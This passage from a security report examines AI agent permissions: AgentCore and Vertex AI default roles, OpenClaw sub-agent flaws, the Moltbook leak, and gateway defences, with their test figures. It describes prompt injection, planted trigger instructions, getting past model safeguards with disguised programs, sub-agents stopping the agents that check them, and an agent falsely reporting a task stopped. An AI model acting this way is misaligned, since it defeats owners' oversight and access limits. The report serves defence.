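where $P(a)$ is now simply the content of its role. Code that uses the credentials directly never passes through the model or its filters, so $G(a)$ drops out and the intruder can do everything in $P(a)$.

This can happen without any flaw in the software. AWS has a permission that lets someone run commands with full administrator rights inside an agent's machine. BeyondTrust points out that these commands bypass the model, and that AWS's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes the permission. An employee who has it can therefore use the agent's role, even to reach files that their own account cannot open. If the employee may also create agents and attach roles to them, they can choose a more powerful role. AWS recommends withholding the permission from anyone who doesn't need to run commands directly. Agents that identify callers by signed login tokens instead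 of AWS permissions reject such commands even from someone who has the permission.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that AWS and the training organisation SANS similarly regard written instructions as suggestions. They recommend default-deny, under which the system refuses every action not expressly allowed. Instructions still help keep an agent from doing work nobody asked for, but they were not enough in ServiceNow's salary test, where the agent's permissions did not rule out the change.

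### The flaw in AgentCore's package installer

In September 2026, Phantom Labs, the research team at the privileged-access software company BeyondTrust, published two flaws in the Python toolkit for writing AgentCore agents. Both were in a function that installs software packages in a code interpreter. The function inserted the package's name into a command without checking it strictly enough, so an attacker could put their own command in the name.

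Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that AWS needed two attempts to fix this. The original check rejected names containing forbidden characters, but its list of those characters was incomplete. In April AWS replaced it with a pattern that names had to match, but the researcher, Sergio Garcia, found that one part of the pattern accepted almost anything. The July version tightens the pattern. It also makes the system read each name as plain text, which addresses the cause more directly than guessing what an attacker might type.

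Garcia read the temporary credentials of the interpreter's role. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, lists three conditions that all had to hold:

- Text that an attacker could influence reached the installer. It could come from a user, from a document the agent was processing, or from a list of required packages in someone else's code.
- The developer was using a vulnerable version of the toolkit.
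- The owner had created a custom interpreter and attached a role to it.

The simplest installations were not exposed because they did not meet the third condition. Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* notes that the default interpreter AWS supplies includes Amazon's command-line program but no credentials for it. Where an interpreter had a role, the role's permissions determined what the attacker gained, and an excessively broad role could give access to other AWS services. The virtual machine's isolation held throughout, so the attacker could reach outside it only through the role.

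Both flaws scored 7.3 under the older version of CVSS and 8.4 under the newer one, regardless of the role the owner had attached. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), the bulletin on the second flaw, describes the attacker as a "remote authenticated user". That description seems too narrow if the text can arrive in a document, because the document's author may not have an account.

AWS told customers to install version 1.18.1 or later and not to pass the function any package names from untrusted sources or from a model. Its earlier bulletin, on the first flaw, had given stricter advice to customers who could not update immediately, telling them to allow only a fixed list of approved packages written into the application. That workaround also protected against the second flaw, but the first fix alone did not.

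Garcia said that an agent's credentials are "only as safe as the smallest piece of untrusted input that reaches it". This fairly describes how easily someone might steal them, but stolen credentials give an intruder little access if the role is narrow. In line with this, BeyondTrust advises attaching no role where the code doesn't need AWS and a tightly limited one where it does. It also advises closer monitoring, since the intruder's requests could look like the application's normal work. By default, AWS's activity log records the creation of an interpreter but not its later use.

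### A default role that covered every agent

In *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at where broad roles come from. AWS's starter toolkit sets up an agent with little work from the developer. It creates the agent's running environment, a memory store, a place for its container image (the packaged copy of its program) and a role. Unit 42 calls the result "Agent God Mode" because the role applied to every resource of each kind in the account, not only to the new agent's own.

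Unit 42 found that an agent with this role could do four things beyond its own work:

- It could read and alter other agents' memories. To do so, it needed the identifier of the memory store.
- It could download every container image in the account, including those of programs that had nothing to do with agents. Images can contain source code and settings, and the one that Unit 42 examined also contained the identifier of that agent's memory store.
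- It could run code in any interpreter in the account. An interpreter acts under its own role, which may have more permissions than the agent's.
- It could start any other agent.

The memory identifier was hard to guess, but it gave no real protection once the same role opened the image that contained it. With $A$ for all the agents in the account and $I$ for all its interpreters, the reach of any single agent became

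$$R(a) = \bigcup_{b \in A} P(b) \,\cup\, \bigcup_{i \in I} P(i)$$

A company might have a public agent that answers questions about opening hours and an internal one that handles salaries. With the default role, someone who took over the public agent could try to do anything the salary agent can do. This is an upper limit, because the salary agent's model might refuse a strange request. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a powerful role is more dangerous on an interpreter than on an agent.

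Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes a repeatable test of the same weakness. The test puts two agents in one account, a victim and a malicious agent that has the toolkit's role.

Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker had already compromised. In October 2026, another security company, Zenity, showed that a single chat message to a publicly accessible agent was enough to obtain its credentials. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, reports that these credentials gave access to the source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys of all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* adds that the researchers could delete conversations and take them over by tampering with the chat history. Cornelißen considers only the way the credentials were obtained new, since cloud teams have known for years what a broad role allows.

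### Google's default identity for agents

On Google's Vertex AI, an agent acts through a service account. By default, Google created and managed this account. In *Double Agents*, also from spring 2026, Unit 42 deployed its own agent with a tool that revealed the service account's credentials.

The credentials gave read access to all the files in the customer project's cloud storage, whether or not the agent needed them. The researchers also used them to download some of Google's private container images, which make up the core of Vertex AI's agent service, and to see the names of others. Google confirmed that the account could not have altered the images Google uses in production, so an attacker could not have used those images to reach other customers.

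The credentials had token scopes covering Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which customers could not edit. The scopes alone did not give an agent access to the data, because the agent also needed a permission that Google did not grant by default. Unit 42 still reasonably objects to the scopes, because a customer who later grants such a permission for one purpose may give the agent more access than intended.

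The test assumes that an attacker can get a malicious agent deployed. An outsider would first have to break in or persuade a developer to install a shared agent that looks useful. XM Cyber found two other ways in Vertex AI for someone with minimal permissions inside a project to take over Google's highly privileged service accounts.

### A default role beside a narrow one

The broad column below gives what the researchers found. The narrow one limits the same permissions to what a particular agent needs.

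| Permission | Default | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore: agent memory | Read and change any agent's memory in the account | Read and change the agent's own memory |
| AgentCore: container images | Download any image in the account | Download the agent's own image |
| AgentCore: code interpreters | Run code in any of them | Run code in one chosen interpreter, with no role if the code doesn't need AWS |
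| AgentCore: other agents | Start any of them | Start only those that the task requires |
| Vertex AI: cloud storage | Read every file in the project | Read only the storage that the task requires |

An intruder who takes over an agent with the narrow role can still read that agent's conversations and misuse its legitimate functions, which would be serious for the salary agent. But an intruder who breaks into the opening-hours agent can no longer use it to reach the salary agent.

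### Who should have narrowed the roles

Cloud providers generally protect the machines and underlying software, and leave customers to decide who may do what in their accounts. AWS and Google both initially answered Unit 42 in line with this division. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the toolkit's roles were for development and testing, and told the researchers that the roles "should never be used in a production system". Google documented how Vertex AI uses accounts and recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own. It also changed how its developer kit deploys agents, though Unit 42 does not say whether this narrowed the permissions. When XM Cyber reported its findings, Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

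Only the customer knows whether an agent needs the salary database, as the providers say. But AWS's toolkit had just created the agent's memory store and the repository for its image, so it could have limited the role to those two. It could have granted access to other agents and interpreters only when the developer named them. Some applications would then have failed at first with a missing-permissions error, but as with Paperclip's unguarded routes, developers notice a default that is too strict sooner than one that is too loose.

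Despite the warning, AWS's documentation for the toolkit also promotes automatic role creation. It lists "Instant Setup" as a benefit and describes the role as having "All required runtime permissions". A developer in a hurry could easily take that to mean the role was finished. AppSec Labs argues that development teams want this kind of convenience, and criticizes AWS for responding to the findings with only a clarification. The claim that most customers keep the default roles is plausible, but none of the researchers counts how many companies run them in production.

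According to Cornelißen, Zenity found that AWS had cut back the role's permissions at some point between June and the end of September 2026, more than six months after Unit 42's first report in November 2025. The change is good evidence that a narrower default was practical all along. In February, AWS had already made it harder to obtain an agent's credentials by chat. It still does not regard what Zenity found as a vulnerability. Owners who set up agents earlier should check their existing roles, because a new default may not change them. Mitigant reports that users should also move from the starter toolkit to AWS's newer command-line program.

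Kelly (2026) reports in *Trust and security top of mind* that AWS made security a focus of its plans for agents at its re:Invent conference in December. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* describes previews of a separate identity for each agent, dollar limits on spending for Bedrock models, and rule checks on agents. Separate identities should make it easier to see which agent did what and to give each one its own permissions, though an owner could still give them all the same broad permissions.

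## OpenClaw and Moltbook: access to other agents and their identities

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that many people run on their own computers. It uses its owner's accounts instead of a cloud role. One installation can run several agents, and in 2026 researchers tested what a rogue agent could do to the others. Early that year, a leak at Moltbook, a social network for such agents, exposed about 1.5 million agent keys. A thief could use a key to post as an agent, but not to control its owner's computer.

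### What agents on one gateway share

OpenClaw appeared in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) lists uses including answering email, running code, checking in for flights and controlling home automation. Many of these jobs require the owner to give it a password, key or token. Kirk quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, who argued that such an agent is useful because it breaks the rule of least privilege.

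In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway passes messages to the agents and determines which tools they get. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats each gateway as a single trust boundary, meant for one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent can use the permissions behind its tools. By default, an unsandboxed agent with tools can also message all the other agents on the gateway and read their conversations. At worst, this lets it use the permissions of every agent on the gateway, much as an agent could under AgentCore's default role.

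The OpenClaw project does not treat this default as a vulnerability and tells people who distrust each other to run separate gateways. The default is reasonable for one person with a laptop but riskier for a small company that runs a public agent beside one that handles payroll.

Owners can narrow the default, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this is easy to get wrong. OpenClaw's permission lists can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, and the rules for which list takes precedence are complicated. An owner can write a policy that passes an audit but doesn't do what they intended.

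### A family tree of agents

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, May 2026) studies what happens after an attacker has taken over one agent, such as one that manages a group chat. It models the agents as a tree in which the main agent can start sub-agents, those sub-agents can start their own, and every sub-agent has exactly one parent.

Each sub-agent has a role, such as planning or checking, and a set of powers over other agents, such as starting or stopping them. It may inherit all, part or none of its parent's memory, which here includes the conversation so far. Some sub-agents do one job and report back, while others keep a conversation open. A secure system should then follow three rules:

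- A sub-agent gets only the part of its parent's memory that its settings allow.
- A sub-agent can use only the tools that its role needs.
- Only an agent's parent or the main agent can stop it.

Cai and colleagues found four classes of flaw that break these rules and demonstrated each on their own OpenClaw installation. They kept most of the default settings but gave the agents access to the command line.

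### Four ways to affect the other agents

The first flaw is that sub-agents inherit the main agent's memory. The researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When someone used the word in a message to the sub-agent, it read out the file, although nobody had given it that instruction. An attacker who plants an instruction in a main agent can therefore also influence sub-agents that it starts later.

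How far a planted instruction spreads depends on how each sub-agent starts. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, as it stood that May, a sub-agent began with a clean conversation unless its parent asked for a copy of the existing one or the sub-agent had its own chat thread. Only Discord, where Cai and colleagues ran their tests, supported such threads. They acknowledge that a one-off sub-agent inherits a planted instruction only if the parent includes it in the sub-agent's starting instructions.

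Copying causes the second flaw, diverging memory. If $m_a(t)$ is the parent's memory at time $t$, a child that starts at time $t_0$ with a full copy has

$$m_b = m_a(t_0)$$

If the owner later finds the planted instruction and deletes it from the parent, the child still has it. The owner has to find every copy, whereas a false entry in Ruflo's shared memory was in one store.

In the test for this flaw, the main agent checked that a shared file was marked safe and recorded the result. A sub-agent then changed the file, but the main agent's record still described it as verified. This is dangerous because a rogue agent could alter something after another agent has approved it. However, the same problem can occur whenever two programs share a file, and the test doesn't show a sub-agent acting on an instruction that the main agent has withdrawn.

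The third flaw is missing access control. In the version tested, every sub-agent, whatever its role, got all tools except those for managing sessions. The researchers gave a sub-agent a harmful program with a harmless-looking file name to get around the model provider's safeguards. The sub-agent ran the program and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw didn't block this or ask for confirmation. A rogue sub-agent with a very narrow job could therefore install a program that keeps running after the sub-agent finishes.

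This also happens outside OpenClaw. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in several modes. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside its project folder exactly when its parent could.

The fourth flaw lets one agent stop another. Cai and colleagues had the main agent start two sub-agents, one to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and one to update it every ten seconds. They told the first sub-agent to stop the second, and it did, although it was not the second's parent. A rogue agent could use this flaw to stop an agent that was checking its work. The owner might notice that an agent was missing, but possibly only after the damage was done.

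Cai and colleagues attribute the stop to the agent's "reasoning layer" rather than to a particular tool. This explanation is incomplete because a model can end another program only through some tool. OpenClaw's stop function was supposed to work only on an agent's own children, so the sub-agent may have used the command line. If so, restricting the stop function alone would not prevent such stops.

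Conversely, an owner might believe they have shut down a rogue agent's work when it is still running. In the tests for *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task while the task's process kept running, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping background tasks.

### Other models and later versions

Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and reproduced the flaws with all five. They conclude that changing the model does not help because the fault is in the software around it. The results support this, but they do not report how many attempts each model needed or how often it refused.

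They also compared OpenClaw with the agent programs Hermes and Agent Zero. Both start only one-off helpers with a prepared set of instructions, so less memory passes down and the fourth flaw does not arise in the same form. Neither enforces a list of tools for each role, though Hermes asks the user before running some dangerous commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the programs' smaller set of features, so it could disappear as the programs gain more.

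OpenClaw has since changed in both directions. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* lists tools that ordinary sub-agents now always lose, including those for configuring the gateway, scheduling tasks and sending messages to other sessions. Helpers also inherit restrictions placed on their parents. But whereas in May a sub-agent could not start its own helpers by default, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* now allows five levels of them. Every agent can also fall back on the gateway's shared login profiles, and no setting prevents this. If $S_g$ is the set of shared credentials on gateway $g$, then even the lowest helper $b$ has

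$$\bigcup_{s \in S_g} P(s) \subseteq P(b)$$

unless the limits on its tools stop it from using them. An owner who wants to keep a credential from one agent therefore has to keep it out of the shared profiles.

### Claw Chain: from a sandbox to the owner's permissions

An owner can run an agent in a sandbox to give it less access than the owner has. *Claw Chain* (2026), by the data-security company Cyera, describes four flaws that undermined this restriction. Cyera considered an attacker whose code was already running in OpenClaw's sandbox, perhaps because of a malicious plugin or prompt injection.

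Two of the flaws let that code read and write files outside the folders it was supposed to use. A third exposed secrets in environment variables, because OpenClaw's check on commands did not fully match what the commands did when they ran. The fourth let a program on the same machine declare itself the owner, because OpenClaw did not check that claim against the login the program had used. As the owner, the program could change the gateway's configuration, schedule tasks and manage the environment in which agents run.

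Once the agent could act as the owner, it had access to the platform's own permissions, much as Paperclip's agents could edit their own settings. The identity flaw scored 7.8, compared with 9.6 for the flaw that allowed writing outside the sandbox, probably because an attacker already needed a running program and a valid token on the machine. But for an owner who had connected a company's mail and cloud accounts, the identity flaw may have been the more damaging of the two.

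OpenClaw's developers fixed all four flaws on 23 April, about three weeks before Cyera published them. Cyera advised owners to replace every secret that OpenClaw could read. It cites counts from two search engines of about 65,000 and about 180,000 OpenClaw servers open to the internet. These counts are rough, as the gap between them shows, and neither measures the number of vulnerable servers or victims. Cyera describes its own research and does not report any attacks on real systems.

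### More authority for a familiar name

A rogue agent may not need to break a limit if another agent trusts it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether an orchestrator, the agent that hands out work, gives a sub-agent more authority because of its display name.

They built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations, such as a web page with hidden instructions. In each task, an orchestrator had four sub-agents. One secretly had a risky goal, and the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator could not change any files itself, so harm could come only through a sub-agent it had authorised.

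Each sub-agent could have a label giving its model, its tier (expensive or cheap), or whether it came from the same model family as the orchestrator. The researchers showed the true labels, swapped them or hid them. In one task, a user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning program would delete every cache folder. A sub-agent from outside the orchestrator's family, falsely labelled as belonging to it, got permission to act and ran the program. The sub-agent that did belong to the family only inspected the program, and another sub-agent checked the result after the deletion.

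The study covers 27,826 valid runs, with eight models as orchestrators in three agent programs, including OpenClaw. The figures on family labels come from one of the other programs, OpenCode:

| What happened in the task | True family labels | Swapped family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's answer | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky sub-agent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
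| Its answer became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its answer determined what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Swapping the labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky answer but had a much smaller effect on the final action. Some of the difference could come from the models behind the sub-agents, which change along with the labels in the examples that Mao and colleagues publish.

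The orchestrators also usually acted on the risky answer when another sub-agent contradicted it. They did so in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range from 48% to 100% across the 16 combinations of model and program. In OpenCode, when the orchestrator could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no contradiction.

OpenClaw delivered a safer second opinion to the orchestrator in only 20.0% of its tasks, compared with 65.6% for OpenCode. The rate within OpenClaw also varied by model. It was 61.0% with GLM-5.2 and 7.0% with MiniMax-M2.5.

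Mao and colleagues found that hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements but slightly worsened the score for harm at the end of the task in two of the three programs. Proving that the labels were genuine worsened that score in all three. This makes sense because a sub-agent can be the model it claims to be and still have a harmful goal.

### The exposure of Moltbook's database

Moltbook launched in late January 2026 as a discussion site where agents post, comment and vote. An owner registers an agent, and Moltbook issues a key that the agent uses to post. The founder said that AI had written all the site's code.

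On 31 January Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's public code contained a database key. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, as long as the owner also sets rules about which records each visitor may access, but Moltbook had not set those rules.

The database held about 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. It listed only about 17,000 human owners, roughly one for every 88 agents, so the number of keys greatly overstates the number of people affected. Anyone could register agents in bulk, and Moltbook could not tell whether an agent was an AI or a person with a script. The emails came from owners and from people who had signed up for a planned product for developers.

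Moltbook's team closed the gaps in stages, finishing just over three hours after Wiz first contacted them. The first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records, but they could still edit posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. O'Reilly had independently found the same mistake. Two discoveries so soon after launch suggest that others could have found it too, but Wiz does not report any criminal use of the keys.

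### Posting as an agent and controlling a computer

Someone who steals an agent's Moltbook key could post and send messages as that agent. Kirk gives the example of a popular agent that starts promoting a cryptocurrency fraud. People might blame the agent's owner for the posts, and other users who trust the posts might lose money.

Moltbook used the key only to identify which agent was posting. The key did not let the thief run commands on the owner's computer, read the owner's mail or use the owner's calendar. OpenClaw's access to mail and files came from other credentials, which the owner had given it.

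A post could still reach those permissions indirectly, through prompt injection against another agent that reads it, a risk that Tenable warns about. If $P(k)$ is what key $k$ permits on Moltbook, and $F$ is the set of agents that read the thief's posts and obey them, the thief's reach is at most

$$P(k) \cup \bigcup_{b \in F} R(b)$$

If no agent obeys, only $P(k)$ is left. A well-known name might make $F$ larger, since more agents would read the posts and some might trust them more. The study of labels makes the added trust plausible, but it tested orchestrators choosing among sub-agents, not agents reading a public site. The ability to edit any post was more dangerous than one agent's key, because an attacker could put instructions into posts that many agents were already reading.

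*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that the login for OpenClaw's gateway is closely tied to control over what agents execute. In February 2026, Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied a victim's OpenClaw settings, including the gateway token. According to The Hacker News (2026), a thief with such a token could connect to the victim's OpenClaw if its port was open to the network, or pose as the victim's software in requests to the gateway.

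| What the thief has | What it allows directly | What the thief still needs to control a computer |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's Moltbook key | Posting and sending messages as that agent | An agent that reads the messages, obeys them and can run commands |
| Write access to Moltbook's posts | Changing what any agent appears to have written | The same, but with many more possible readers |
| A model key found in a private message | Running models at the owner's expense | A separate way in |
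| An OpenClaw gateway token | Using the owner's agents and their tools | A gateway that the thief can connect to |

The exposure in the third row happened on Moltbook, where some private conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. The leak could cost those agents' owners money even if nobody posted as their agents.

O'Reilly also found OpenClaw control panels that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet, exposing stored keys, access tokens and full conversation histories. In another test, O'Reilly published a harmless OpenClaw skill, a downloadable set of instructions for a task, and artificially raised its download count. Many people installed the skill, which could have contained code to steal their data.

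Kirk calls Moltbook's database mistake a side issue compared with the access that people willingly give their agents. That is a fair judgement of the 1.5 million keys, because Moltbook could repair its database in an evening. An owner who had connected an agent to work email still had to decide whether it should have that access while reading strangers' posts.

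## Limits on delegated permissions: designs, tests and objections

An owner who lets an agent read strangers' messages and use a work account can still limit the damage if someone takes over the agent. The main limits don't depend on the model detecting an attack, and each takes away a different part of what the attacker could do.

| Limit | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
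| A separate identity for each agent | The other agents' permissions | Everything this agent may do |
| Permissions that can only shrink as agents pass work on | Extra permissions gained by delegating | The permissions of the agent that passed the work on |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Use until then, and renewal from inside the platform |
| Spending caps | Spending above the cap | Any data that the same credential opens |
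| Human approval for irreversible acts | Payments and deletions that an attentive person would refuse | Acts that need no approval, or that the approver does not read |
| Separate machines for coordinating agents and for running tools | The keys and memory of the coordinating program | Whatever the tool machine can contact |

Several of these limits require each agent to have its own identity, because a service can't restrict or cut off one agent if several use the same name. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. It also recommends keeping a register of agents, so that the platform can refuse unlisted ones. The register would stop an intruder from using a new rogue agent unless they could also edit it.

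The same guidance describes a hypothetical support system that checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over one of its components can keep relying on that initial check. The agencies therefore recommend checking every request and withdrawing any extra permission as soon as the sub-task that needed it ends. Airbyte moved to short-lived, narrow credentials for similar reasons.

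### Bounded Agents: a rule for passing on authority

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives an exact rule for permissions that can only shrink. The argument behind it is that an agent without permission to send email can't leak documents by email, whatever an attacker writes to it, so permissions should limit the damage even when the model obeys the attacker completely.

The design assumes that an attacker can plant text for agents to read and can learn the agents' limits by trial and error. The attacker can also take full control of one component for one session, whether that is a sub-agent, a tool server or the orchestrator. But the design assumes that the attacker can't take over the gateway that checks each request, the program that applies the rules, the log or the signing keys.

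Each agent has a scope made up of four sets: the resources it may use ($Q$), the types of action it may take ($K$), the classes of data it may handle ($C$) and the combinations of actions it may not perform ($X$). When one agent passes work to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

$$(Q_1, K_1, C_1, X_1) \sqcap (Q_2, K_2, C_2, X_2) = (Q_1 \cap Q_2,\; K_1 \cap K_2,\; C_1 \cap C_2,\; X_1 \cup X_2)$$

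The helper gets only the permissions that both scopes allow, and it inherits every prohibition from either one. The gateway calculates these limits, so an agent can't give a helper more permissions than the agent has.

This changes the earlier formula for reach, in which an agent gained the permissions of every agent it could call. A helper $b$ working for agent $a$ now has at most $P(a) \cap P(b)$, so

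$$R(a) = P(a) \cup \bigcup_{b \in D(a)} \bigl(P(a) \cap P(b)\bigr) = P(a)$$

Delegation adds no permissions, so an owner can see everything an agent can do from its own list of permissions. But this list has to include everything the agent's helpers will do for it. An invoice agent could no longer ask a mail agent to send reminders unless the owner had also given the invoice agent permission to send mail. A lead agent with many kinds of helper would still be a valuable target for attackers.

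Muruaga also gives each session a risk budget, which agents use up as they act. By default, each agent's ceiling is 0.7 times that of whoever gave it the work. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry counts 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72 and a production database 0.88. If the user starts with a ceiling of 1, the orchestrator gets 0.7, its sub-agent 0.49 and the sub-agent's helper 0.343. The sub-agent could use the team document but not the customer record, and its helper could use neither. Muruaga proves that the maximum reach never increases along the chain. But the proof allows the reach to stay the same, so an owner who sets no narrower roles or ceilings gains little.

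### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

An agent may legitimately need to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. If it does both in one session, it can leak a document without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's gateway therefore records what the agents in a session have done and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It can also block longer sequences, for cases where an attacker copies the document elsewhere before sending it.

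The finance manager's invoice reminders need this combination because the agent reads accounts and then writes to customers. Muruaga lets whoever starts a session permit an otherwise forbidden pair by declaring the session's purpose in advance. The prohibition then does not protect that session, so a separate check must ensure that each customer gets only their own invoice.

The gateway also requires human approval when an action's score for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity exceeds a threshold. Each approval works once, for one exact action, so an intruder can't reuse the approval for a €50 refund to send €5,000. If the gateway can't write to its log, it refuses the action.

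### What the tests found

Muruaga tested the design on three public collections of simulated attacks. In the AgentDojo tests, the software inserted the attacker's tool request after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attack had already worked on the model. The InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) tests were fixed checks of whether the gateway would block a given request, so every attack succeeds without the gateway.

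| Test and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB: disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| ASB: stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
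| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The design was much better at stopping data theft than direct harm. Theft usually takes two steps, reading and sending, and the gateway can block the second, while direct harm may take only one permitted action. For example, if an agent is allowed to make payments, the gateway doesn't check whether the payee is correct. Muruaga leaves such checks to other software.

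The results also depend heavily on how complete the rules are. When Muruaga removed a single forbidden pair from the InjecAgent rules, the rate of successful data theft rose from 0 to 39.9 per cent. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Four succeeded because the rules did not forbid deleting after reading. The other 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, mostly creating calendar events.

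This is good evidence that a gateway can enforce such rules even when the model fails completely, but weaker evidence of how much protection a company would get. Muruaga designed both the rules for each test setting and the attacks meant to get around them, and has no results from a working business. The simulated attacker also inserted requests at one fixed point and did not adapt over a long conversation.

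### When more than one component falls

If an attacker controls two agents in the same session, each still has only its own scope, and neither scope can exceed that of the agent or user that assigned their work. The two agents also share one history, so one can't read a secret and leave the other to send it. This protection requires the gateway to check their requests one at a time, because if it checked both at once, each might pass before the gateway had recorded the other.

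But the history ends with the session. An attacker who controls agents in two sessions could have one read a document and the other send it, if the first could leave it somewhere the second could reach, such as agent memory. Neither session's history would contain the forbidden pair of actions. Of Muruaga's 24 prohibited attack variants, only this one succeeded. Preventing it would require a lasting record of where data came from, which Muruaga leaves for future work.

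None of these guarantees holds if an attacker takes over the gateway, the rules or the signing keys. The design assumes this can't happen, but researchers or attackers took over both Ruflo's bridge and LiteLLM's gateways, which were also single points through which agents' requests passed. A company that adopts the design therefore has to protect the gateway from the agents it controls.

### Keeping tools out of the orchestrator

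Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, propose an arrangement for this, based on faults they found in twelve open-source AI tools for security testing. They divide such a system into an orchestrator, which runs the agents and holds the keys, and workers, which carry out commands in containers. Their design treats every worker as if an attacker already controlled it:

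- Workers hold no secrets. If a tool needs a key, the orchestrator makes the request for it.
- The orchestrator runs as few tools as possible. Even a tool that only saves reports could overwrite other files if it didn't check file names properly.
- The two run in separate containers on separate network segments and share no folders. They have one narrow channel for commands and results, and another for finished files, where a person or a program can inspect each file.
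- All of a worker's outgoing traffic passes through a separate server, which allows only approved destinations. The worker can't change that list.

Some tools need unusual privileges, such as direct access to the network. Pasquini and colleagues propose putting each such tool in its own container and letting the model choose only from a short list of ordinary settings. The other workers could then run without those privileges.

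An attacker who controls a worker can still misuse any access the network rules allow. The design is also more complicated than running everything in one container, and each extra connection needs its own checks. Keeping tools out of the orchestrator makes a takeover less likely but does not reduce the damage from one, because the orchestrator still holds all the keys.

### An invented example: five agents and three break-ins

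The effect of such a takeover depends on where each limit is enforced. In this invented example, a company runs five agents on one platform. The agents can't delegate to each other and never hold credentials. They send each request to the platform, which checks it against its own rules, attaches a credential and forwards it to the service. The service then checks whether the credential permits the request.

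| Agent | What the platform's rules allow | What the service allows |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Read invoices | Read and edit invoices |
| Mail | Send mail | Send and read mail |
| Refunds | Read payments, and refund up to €500 a day | Read payments, and refund up to €2,000 a day |
| Support | Read and answer tickets | Read, answer and delete tickets |
| Code | Read code and propose changes | Read code, propose changes and approve them |

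If each verb counts as one permission, the platform's rules allow 8 in total and the services allow 12. Let $L(a)$ be what the platform's rules allow agent $a$, and $V(a)$ what the service allows the agent's credential. In normal operation both apply:

$$P(a) = L(a) \cap V(a)$$

**All five agents share one credential.** The platform identifies agents by their credential, so it can't tell these five apart and has to allow each of them whatever any of them needs. An attacker who takes over the invoice agent gets

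$$\bigcup_{a \in A} \bigl(L(a) \cap V(a)\bigr)$$

which is all 8 permissions, including refunds of up to €500 a day.

**Each agent has its own credential.** The same attacker gets only $L(a) \cap V(a)$, which for the invoice agent is permission to read invoices. Averaged across the five agents, the attacker gets 1.6 permissions instead of 8.

**The attacker takes over the platform.** The platform can issue or use all five credentials, and the attacker can ignore or rewrite its rules. $L(a)$ therefore drops out:

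$$\bigcup_{a \in A} V(a)$$

| What the attacker controls | Permissions | Most the attacker can refund in a day |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent, with a shared credential | 8 | €500 |
| The invoice agent, with its own credential | 1 | Nothing |
| The refund agent, with its own credential | 2 | €500 |
| The platform | 12 | €2,000 |

Giving each agent its own credential no longer helps in the last case. The €500 limit is also gone, because it existed only in the platform's settings. The €2,000 limit remains because the payment service enforces it on its own machines. If the company had set that limit to €500 and removed the four unused permissions at the services, the attacker would have 8 permissions and could refund up to €500 a day.

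The same is true of human approval. An intruder who controls the platform can switch off its approval screen, but can't switch off a confirmation that the bank requires from a manager's phone.

A service's limits work only if the platform can't change them. If the platform's credential could also administer the payment account, an intruder could raise the refund limit before issuing any refunds. LiteLLM's experimental agent platform held a similar token, which could have been used to remove the approval rule for releases.

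Services can't replace the platform's rules entirely, though. The payment service records how much the company has refunded today, but not which customer complained, so a rule that ties each refund to a ticket has to run somewhere with access to both. Muruaga therefore keeps the services' own checks in place behind the gateway. It makes sense for the platform to enforce detailed rules about the task and for the service to cap the damage at what the company could bear.

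### Do narrow permissions make agents less useful?

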